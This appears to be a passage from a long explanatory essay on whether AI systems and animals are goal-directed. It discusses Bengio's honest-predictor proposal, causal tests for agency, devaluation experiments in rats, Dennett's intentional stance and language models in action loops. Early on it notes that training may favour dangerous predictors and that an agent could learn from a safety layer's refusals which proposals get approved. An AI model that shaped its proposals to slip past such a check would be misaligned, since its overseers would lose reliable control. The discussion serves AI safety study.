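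Even if dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors, they may not be rare among trained ones. Bengio and colleagues assume that training doesn't favor the dangerous ones, but experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that an apparently innocent addition, population-based training, can make it do so. Population-based training breaks the rule of consequence-invariance, so the experiments don't refute the design, but they do suggest that the rule is hard to keep. A developer breaks it by comparing several predictors and keeping the one with the best public record, and customers break it when their purchases decide which predictor gets a successor.

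Consequence-invariance is stricter than the petrol example requires, because it forbids the first site from learning from shortages that its own forecasts helped to cause, even though that site doesn't steer. The extra strictness seems sensible after the Q-learning result, in which a learner set to ignore future rewards still behaved as if it were giving up present reward for them. But the rule would also exclude much of the data that a widely used predictor's successors need, because the predictor will have affected that data.

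There are also practical doubts. Bengio and colleagues say what sorting the training text must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Even a working system might not reveal everything it has learned. In the same talk, Bengio accepts that the approach doesn't fully solve this problem, but maintains that the predictor wouldn't lie. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. He says the biggest practical objection used to be that people want agents.

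Bengio now believes that the honest predictor can become part of a capable agent without losing its guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer checks those estimates against safety limits before allowing the change. The predictor in such a system could be passive, but the agent would still select its proposals for their effects. Unless its designers prevented it, the agent would also learn from refusals which proposals get approved.

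## Would the system behave differently if its actions had different effects?

An outsider usually can't look inside a forecaster to see how it selects its forecasts. Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food or because pressing has become automatic, and its behavior ordinarily looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, experimenters change what the lever does or how much the rat wants the food, then watch whether it presses less.

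*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would do the same thing if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think this definition is better than those based only on a system's actual behaviour, such as how far a goal compresses a description of that behaviour, because the rock actually blocks the water as well as a valve would.

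### Actions and habits

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard tests. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less, even though the food is as good as before. In outcome devaluation, pressing still produces the food, but the food loses its value, for example because the animal has just eaten its fill of it.

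A full animal might press less simply because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment that controlled for this by feeding mice for 45 minutes before each test, on one day with the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing and on another day with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other one.

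Illness also devalues food. In 1981 Adams and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill with injections after they ate the pellets. These rats later pressed less than rats that had eaten the pellets and been ill at separate times.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment with a longer task. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order for a drink of water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After fifteen sessions, the rats had one half-hour session in which the same sequence earned sugar water. Eight rats got the injection straight afterwards, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

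The next day, all the rats had half an hour with the lever and the chain but no reward. The rats that had been immediately injected performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

Withholding the reward matters because a drop in responding before any sugar arrives must come from something the rat has already learned. When the rats could earn sugar again in a later session, both groups began at a similar rate, and the group that associated sugar with illness soon cut back on both actions, but any animal that learns from bad results would do that.

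In a second experiment, every rat got the injection straight after the sugar, but half tasted sugar again before the test. These rats performed the first action less often than the others, and the second about equally often. Balleine and colleagues concluded that the first action depends on the rat's experience of the sugar since its illness. They attributed the change in the second action, the one just before the reward, to a more automatic process of the kind Pavlov studied in dogs. So an animal that responds less after devaluation isn't always acting for the sake of the outcome. And a rat can keep working for something it would now dislike because it hasn't found out yet. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already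 eaten the pellets in that state.

With enough practice, rats may stop responding to devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a habit as behaviour that may still get an animal to its goal but runs without the goal in memory. The same lever press can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat no longer experiences its reward changing with how much it presses, and not because of the amount of practice itself. A well-trained rat loses that experience because it presses so steadily. As evidence, he noted that habits also develop after little training if the rate of reward depends only weakly on the rate of pressing.

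Both rats meet Larry Wright's criterion, which depends on what pressing has produced in the past. Dickinson's tests are stricter because they require the rat to respond to what pressing would produce now.

### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

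0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Setting off to the left succeeds in the other 30 per cent of cases. Now suppose the slip probability rises to 0.75. The chance of success for setting off to the right becomes

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and setting off to the left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese and knows about the ice will switch to the left, while a clockwork mouse that always rolls right will keep rolling right. The change has to be big enough to matter. At a slip probability of 0.4, the right is still the better choice, with a 58 per cent chance of success, so a mouse that understood the ice perfectly would behave just like the clockwork one.

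Kenton and colleagues describe this situation with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the slip probability, and the mechanism for getting cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

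If an experimenter picks up the mouse on one trial and puts it in the left-hand square, she changes its position but gives it no chance to adjust beforehand. If she makes the ice more slippery for hundreds of trials, the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. The definition of an agent concerns changes the mouse can learn about, so she has to measure its policy after it has settled down. For example, the rats that had not tasted the sugar again didn't change their first action, but it would be wrong to infer that they didn't care what the sugar was like.

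### Finding the goal by experiment

The first algorithm in *Discovering Agents* changes one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow if the remaining variable responds. Changing the slip probability changes the mouse's policy, so an arrow runs from the ice to the policy. Another arrow runs from the cheese's location to the policy, because putting the cheese on the left in most trials makes left the better choice. These arrows run against the order of events in a single trial, where the mouse chooses first and slips afterwards. The mouse learned about the ice on earlier trials, so no later event causes an earlier one.

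The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it probably cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can test this by cutting the connection between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese on most trials wherever it ends up. If the mouse cares only about the cheese, it then has no reason to adjust to the ice. This test resembles contingency degradation, in which food arrives whether or not the rat presses the lever.

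Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the experimenter has no more effects to cut off, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be. She also has to check that this response stops when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, for example because she carries the mouse to a random square every time. If the mouse's policy still responded to where the cheese tends to be, it would be doing so for some reason other than getting the cheese.

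Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks. Each terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's. A second algorithm then labels the first variable a utility, which is something the agent values for its own sake, and the second a decision. In the example, the utility is getting the cheese and the decision is the direction in which the mouse sets off.

"Discovering Agents" proves that its two algorithms label everything correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent always responds to a change in the best possible way and that only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. Real mice don't meet the first assumption. The second assumes part of the answer, that nothing except an agent's decision adapts in this way. The theorem is therefore more useful for working out what each agent wants in a system of known agents than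 for deciding whether something unfamiliar is an agent at all. Even among known agents, the algorithms can make mistakes when the assumptions fail. For example, if a person and a robot helper have exactly the same utility, the algorithm labels them as one agent.

### The thermostat and its engineer

A thermostat by itself fails the test because it can't adapt if a cooler replaces the heater. But if its engineer had known it would be connected to a cooler, she would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

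The tuning program that chose k = 0.9 for the earlier thermostat shows how a creation process can adapt without a person noticing anything. If the heater in its simulation were twice as strong, the total costs would be about 59 for k = 0.4, 363 for k = 0.9, and far more for k = 2, so the program would choose 0.4. A finished thermostat with k = 0.9 does not adjust. It would take a room with the stronger heater from 10 degrees to 27.5, then down to about 12 and back up to 26, and the swings would die down slowly.

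Kenton and colleagues also conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process adapts because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally doesn't adapt once training ends and it is frozen. Suppose a fault makes the charger drain the battery of the cleaning robot that learned to dock. With its learning switched off, the robot would keep driving to the charger. Butlin still counts the robot as an agent because of how it learned to dock, whereas Kenton and colleagues attribute the agency to the learning process, or to that process and the trained policy together.

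On this account, an external cost function can make a process goal-directed even if the function doesn't appear in what the process produces. A stronger heater leads to a smaller k only because the tuning program compares costs. Whether a loop with an external cost function is an agent therefore depends on what we count as part of the system. If the system is only what is inside the thermostat's casing, the cost function is outside it and the system doesn't adapt. If the system includes the tuning program, it does adapt, but the cost function is no longer external.

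However, including the creation process can make the test too easy to pass. A hammer and its maker together count as an agent under this test, since the maker would have chosen another shape if nails were made of glass. But the maker was already an agent, so this result adds nothing to our understanding of hammers. The test is more informative about the tuning program or a reinforcement learning process, which can respond to changes that no person has noticed.

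Natural selection is a harder case. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it and die, although after many generations its descendants might swim the other way. Only the lineage adapts, so the individual bacterium fails the test, as the thermostat does. Barandiaran and colleagues regard a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, so they would take this as a reason to reject the test.

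The test can also distinguish the planning controller from the thermostat that behaves identically in the original room. Suppose a cooler replaces the heater, and someone corrects the planner's model to match. The planner reverses its output at the next step, because it still searches for the output with the lowest cost. The thermostat can't be updated this way, so an engineer would have to rewire its response. But the planner couldn't have discovered the cooler by itself, so whether it is an agent depends on whether correcting its model counts as making it aware of the change. It seems reasonable to say it does, since people also learn about many changes only by being told.

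### Which changes does an agent have to cope with?

Thermostats can compensate for some changes in the effects of their actions. With k = 0.9 and 5 degrees outside, the earlier thermostat held the room at 18.5 degrees by calling for 1.35 units of heat per step. If the heater delivers only half of what the thermostat calls for, the room cools to about 17.3 degrees and the thermostat calls for about 2.45 units. This partly makes up for the weaker heater, though the thermostat's rule for turning temperatures into heat hasn't changed. The thermostat fails if a cooler replaces the heater, because calling for more heat then makes the room colder.

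Young chicks have much the same strengths and weaknesses. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time in a long alley with a familiar food cup. A machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick walked. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so a chick starting 7.6 centimetres away had to walk about 15 centimetres to reach it. For the others, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so walking towards it drove it away, and they could reach it only by turning round and walking away until it caught up with them.

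Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on 99 per cent of trials if only the cup moved, and on 94 per cent if everything they could see moved with it. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, they mostly kept chasing it, and their success rates fell to 35 and 22 per cent respectively. Hershberger took these results as evidence for Powers's perceptual control theory, which predicts that reversing the feedback will disable an animal's approach to food.

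The chicks were very young and had hardly walked before, so older ones might have done better. Some did learn something, since chicks in both reversed conditions reached the cup on four trials in a row, which was required to advance to a more distant starting point. If an agent had to adapt to every change in what its actions do, most of these chicks wouldn't be agents, but it is hard to believe that a hungry chick running after food isn't pursuing it. It is more sensible to conclude that systems adapt to some changes and not others, and that calling a system an agent tells us little unless we also say which changes it can adapt to.

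A frozen policy can also adapt if it has a memory. Suppose a toy mouse on the ice follows a fixed rule of setting off the same way again if its last trip ended in cheese, and the other way if it didn't. With the original slip probability of 0.25, the mouse will set off to the right on 70 per cent of trips in the long run. If the slip probability rises to 0.75, that falls to 30 per cent. The mouse has adapted its behaviour to the new conditions while following the same rule.

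Whether its policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the whole rule, including the use of the last result, it is as fixed as the thermostat's, but if it is the tendency to set off to the right, it has adapted. Kenton and colleagues take the second view of a similar case, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards which is best. They model the effect of earlier rounds as a change in the algorithm's policy for later ones, so the algorithm counts as an agent even though its program never changes.

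This seems right for the bandit algorithm, but the thermostat might then count as an agent too, since its average demand for heat also changes when the heater gets weaker. Someone could require a system to cope with a complete reversal of its actions' effects, which the toy mouse does and the thermostat doesn't. But even the toy mouse would still repeat whatever had last got it some cheese if the cheese became poisonous. Any system that learns has to use some standard of success, and it can't correct that standard by the same kind of learning.

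Habits present the opposite problem, because a creature that learns well can behave as though its policy were frozen. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to their old office a week after the firm has moved fails the test on that drive, even though they know about the move. Kenton and colleagues allow for this, noting that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. The test therefore classifies particular pieces of behaviour better than whole creatures, since a rat with a lever-pressing habit can still be acting for a goal when it looks for water.

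### The choice of variables

The test's result also depends on which variables the experimenter measures. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. If the model omits the readings instead, the designer's goal appears to be a certain kind of thermometer.

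These descriptions are compatible, since the same designer wanted a certain kind of thermometer in order to get correct readings. Labelling the thermometer as a decision means that something adapted the thermometer to its effects, not that the thermometer decides anything. The model may leave out whatever adapted it.

The choice matters more in a reinforcement learning system with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is to make those predictions accurate. The actor's goal is to take the action with the highest predicted reward. A modeller might reasonably regard the actor as a simple mechanism and the critic as the only agent. Kenton and colleagues show that the model would then imply that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its rewards, although it plainly is. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic's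 predictions, the system is a single agent that acts to get reward. An accurate predictor and a simple rule for following its predictions can therefore together form an agent that acts to get reward, even if neither is such an agent alone.

Kenton and colleagues also propose testing whether a system is trying to influence a particular thing by checking whether it would adapt if its actions affected that thing differently. In its simplest form, the test gives the wrong answer for the petrol site that only refitted its forecasts. That site settled on 50 per cent, but it would change to 20 if drivers stopped reacting to forecasts and the stations ran dry in 20 per cent of weeks. It would adapt even though it never chose a forecast for its effects. A better experiment changes only the effects of the forecasts a site didn't publish. If the stations ran dry in half of all weeks whatever the site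 published, the refitting site would stay at 50 per cent. The site that published 0 to make shortages more predictable had shortages in 20 per cent of weeks. If that rate no longer depended on its forecast, it would gain nothing from publishing 0 and would switch to 20.

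## Is goal-directedness in the system or in the observer's description?

The causal test in "Discovering Agents" depends partly on the experimenter, who chooses which variables to measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave observers a larger role. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he first set out the view that something has beliefs and goals if an observer can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. By this standard, a thermostat can have a goal even if nobody can find one inside it, as long as treating it as having a goal reliably predicts its behaviour.

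### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as intended. For example, anyone can tell from its dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves.

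This criterion seems to count everything as goal-directed. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett excluded it because the observer already knew that and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

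The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians could predict human behaviour particle by particle, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replied that such Martians would be missing a real pattern. If a stockbroker ordering 500 shares dialled with different finger movements, or another broker placed the order, the market would respond in the same way. Someone who tracked only particles wouldn't see what these events have in common. Dennett concluded that observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

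Dennett's intentional stance applies to a thermostat, but only weakly. He granted it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, then thought even this too generous. The same mechanism, connected to different parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it is specific to heat. He then imagined adding an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for any other job and makes it more natural to say that the device has beliefs about this room. Dennett found "no magic moment" at which real beliefs begin.

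The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of this but wanted a stricter rule. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a "unity condition", which allows talk of goals only when such talk groups together behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one stimulus and one movement cover every case. But if it digs, stalks or waits, depending on what will get it food this time, the episodes may have nothing in common except getting food. The thermostat fails the condition because one simple rule covers all its behaviour. However, "mechanical description" has to mean something like a simple link between stimulus and response. Otherwise a chess computer would fail too, because a single program covers everything it does.

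### Agents and devices on a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) places the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". For the earlier thermostat with k = 0.4, the rule is more accurate. It correctly predicts that the room will settle at 17 degrees, while someone who assumes the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees will expect the room to reach 20.

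Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between these descriptions into a calculation. If a system is a device, it follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it pursues some goal, more or less competently. An observer who doesn't know which rule or goal it might be can average over many candidates, giving each a weight. Call the probability of the observed behaviour M_d under the average of the rules and M_g under the average of the goals. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

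P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

For example, if the behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the rules and one in ten thousand under the goals, the probability that the system is an agent is about 99 per cent.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate rules depended only on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Each candidate agent took the shortest path to one balloon but made mistakes some proportion of the time.

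When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the goals as under the rules. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the rules by more than 200 million to one, and they also favoured the rules when it turned at each wall it met. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured the goals by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple rule was even less likely to produce such a path. Random movement was classed as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, but this only means that it fitted the rules slightly less badly than the goals.

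One triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. When each agent had to keep a single goal throughout, rules predicted this path much better than goals did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, goals predicted it far better. The result changed because the observer's idea of an agent changed, while the triangle's movements stayed the same. The result for the wall-follower also depends on which goals the observer considers, since "avoid walls" was not one of the four. Because the calculation uses only the path, a clockwork toy with the route to the magenta balloon stored inside it would get the same score as a triangle that planned the route.

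A longer list of rules brings back the problem with Bennett's condition. Suppose the observer considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives shorter ones more weight. One such rule is to calculate the shortest path to the magenta balloon and take it. As Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, roughly the length of the instructions for planning. However long the observer watches, the evidence for an agent can't grow beyond that amount. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, as an observer with a limited computer might. But the method would then favour goals too much, because it ignores the computation that agents need for planning, so goals would need a penalty of their own. The result then depends on how much the observer can compute, which is close to the conclusion that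 Dennett wanted to avoid with the Martians.

### How much better than chance?

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with chance, using a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese in it. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square. The mouse knows where the cheese is and goes to it 80 per cent of the time.

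To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, an observer needs to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave, and such mice could be more or less competent. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The observer chooses the level that best predicts the actual mouse and calculates

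score = average of ln P(move, given the goal) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

The best prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the observer can predict its moves with certainty, so the first term is zero and the score is 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

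The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach. In a simulated grid, the best possible policy scored 37.8 when it had to reach one particular square, and 21.4 when reaching either of two squares was enough. If many behaviors lead to a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any goal it can't affect. If the system's actions make no difference to the goal, every way of behaving is equally successful, and the most random is to choose actions uniformly at random. Predictions of its behavior based on that goal are therefore no better than chance. A weather office can't affect whether it rains, so it scores zero for the goal of rain, however accurate its forecasts are.

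The office can still score highly for accuracy, because its choice of forecast affects whether the forecast matches the weather. Suppose the office forecasts rain when the barometer is low and dry weather when it is high, and is right on 80 per cent of days. Given the barometer reading, the goal of accuracy predicts every forecast the office makes. The score is therefore 0.69 rather than 0.19, because the measure depends on how well a goal predicts what the system does, not on how often the system succeeds.

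The theorem doesn't help once a forecaster has influence. Suppose the earlier traffic service can publish any whole number of minutes from 0 to 30 and always publishes 15, the only forecast that comes true. The goal of accuracy predicts its behaviour perfectly, but so does the goal of making the delay exactly 15 minutes. Both goals get the highest possible score, ln 31 or about 3.4, even if the service never evaluated which delay would be better.

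It is also hard to separate means from ends with this measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as highly for goals about the nearer outcome as for goals about the distant one. A system with a goal for next week will therefore seem to have goals for tomorrow too. The causal test can sometimes separate the two by breaking the link between them, for example by giving the mouse its cheese wherever it ends up.

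An observer can also choose a goal that the system is bound to meet. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about outcomes, not about the system's own actions. They treat a score as the evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

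### A goal for every machine

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system if the observer knew how it would respond to any inputs. An attribution consists of an imaginary environment, which the system supposedly believes it is in, and a success signal that may occur there. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible in the imaginary environment, regardless of what the real environment is like.

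Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For any machine that always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs, an observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. The machine's behaviour is then the only optimal one. An observer could, for example, attribute to a toilet tank the belief that closing its valve at any other water level would make success impossible. A machine that acts partly at random also has a permissible attribution, such as a world where all actions are equally good, but no attribution makes its behaviour the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go theorem. An observer can't identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal.

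Beliefs that explain actions can also be poor forecasts. Suppose a lost hiker fires a flare, and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody has seen it. If somebody has, rescuers will come whatever she does next, so she should plan as though nobody saw it. An observer could infer from her behaviour that she is certain nobody did, a belief that would be wrong nine times out of ten as a forecast. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if a system has no limits on its memory, an observer may always update the beliefs attributed to it by adding the new evidence and assuming, as here, that the system hasn't yet succeeded.

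McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions. It allows an observer to attribute an absurd belief to the toilet tank as well as to make more useful attributions, much as the theorem about good regulators let an observer attribute a belief to a doorstop.

### Frames and missing cheese

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency requires first choosing a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that each depends on such a choice.

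Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that they call arbitrary. An observer first has to draw a boundary around the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. The observer also has to decide whether the system is the source of its actions, and the causal test can give different results depending on which variables the model includes. A reward function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs some principle for preferring one goal to another. Finally, the observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation, because a thermostat's output varies with its input but its rule stays the same.

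Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They remove the cheese from MacDermott's example. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so nobody can tell from the mouse's movements whether it wants some. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour again looks the same as the best behaviour, and the mouse affects the outcome only if the observer counts its route as part of the outcome.

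MacDermott's measure gives a mouse in a maze without cheese a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is a good reason not to read zero as "has no goal", since a hungry mouse searching an empty maze may want cheese as much as any other mouse. But the observer can put the cheese back and watch again, so the example shows only that one set-up may provide no evidence of a goal, not that the mouse has no goal to find.

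Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measurement, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. They also ask how finely to describe a goal, which is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry.

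They doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But a network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so anyone could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the weights.

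### Which descriptions survive an experiment?

A measurement can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle, in which case the choice wouldn't be arbitrary.

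Experiments can rule out some descriptions. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as having that goal. Similarly, someone could say that the earlier open-loop heater's goal is to keep the room at 18.5 degrees. That description predicts more heat on a colder night, but the heater gives the same amount whatever the weather. The thermostat with k = 0.9 does turn up the heat on colder nights.

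No such experiment would rule out McGregor's trivial goals, because the observer has fitted them to everything the system would ever do. As with the lectern's desire to stay put, the observer has to know what the system will do before writing the goal down. In a fairer test, the observer would choose a goal after seeing some of the behaviour and then use it to predict the rest.

Even a goal that passes this test may fail to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A commenter on the online essay *grokking the intentional stance* raised this problem with predictions that AI will cause human extinction. The intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well so far, but only in circumstances where extinction wasn't a possible result. The commenter concluded that such arguments need further support, such as details of how the system works.

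Changing part of a system's mechanism can provide stronger evidence about its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a neural network that looks for cheese in mazes. The researchers identified eleven internal channels that seemed to track the cheese and edited them to send the network to squares they chose. Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695, where 1 would mean that the network was certain to take the path to the chosen square. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways to track it. Still, it would be surprising that editing one channel could redirect the network so often if the goal existed only in the observer's description.

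Experiments can also help decide how finely to describe a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the target every time, so an observer couldn't tell whether it also wanted keys for their own sake. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The model therefore treated the key mostly as a means of reaching the target, but was still somewhat drawn to the key itself.

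To explain the model's mistakes, the same researchers trained a second program to reconstruct a rough map of the model's surroundings, as the model represented them, from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been correct. Someone who judged the model only by its behaviour would have counted those moves as evidence against the goal. Some of them may have fitted the map by chance, since the model had only four possible moves. It is also unclear whether the model used the map, because editing single layers where the researchers had read it had no effect. The model's behaviour changed only when they edited all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text.

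Sometimes no experiment can distinguish between two descriptions of a system's goal. An observer could say that the thermostat with a candle under its sensor wants a warm room, or that it only wants a certain reading. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test, because the sensor is the thermostat's only source of information about the room. Dennett held that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a system has, although it is an objective fact that the evidence cannot settle the question. His improved thermostat can also see shivering people. If it turned up the heat when it saw them, despite the candle, it would be wrong to say that it only wants a certain reading.

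## Does a language model become an agent when it is placed in an action loop?

Developers first train a language model to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to make the actual next token more probable. At this stage the model is much like a weather office that fits its forecasts to old records. Developers can then connect it to a search engine, a file system or a payment service, so that its outputs change what it receives next. Language models are a good test case because a passive predictor can acquire a feedback loop without any change to its parameters.

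### Three loops

The first loop runs while the model is working on a task. A program called a harness builds the model's prompt, carries out the commands in the model's output and adds the results to the next prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system of this kind as a language model plus a harness. Suppose someone asks the model to fix a faulty program. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests, the harness runs them and returns the error message, and the model outputs a change to the code. The prompt gets longer but the model's parameters stay the same, so the model resembles the toy mouse that followed a fixed rule but remembered its last trip.

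The second loop runs from one model to the next and can take months. People publish text a model has written, developers keep records of its conversations, and some of this material ends up in its successors' training data.

In the third loop, reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt many tasks and adjust its parameters to make successful runs more probable. Suppose the model reads the error log first in half of its attempts to repair programs. It succeeds in 80 per cent of those attempts, but in only 40 per cent of the attempts where it edits the code straight away. If the developers train the model only on the successful runs, it will have read the log first in two-thirds of them. Although the developers never rewarded reading the log itself, the model comes to do it more often because it leads to successful repairs later, which is the kind of learning that Butlin requires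 of an agent. A model trained only to predict records of human programmers would read the log about as often as they did, whether or not it helped.

### A predictor that can play any part

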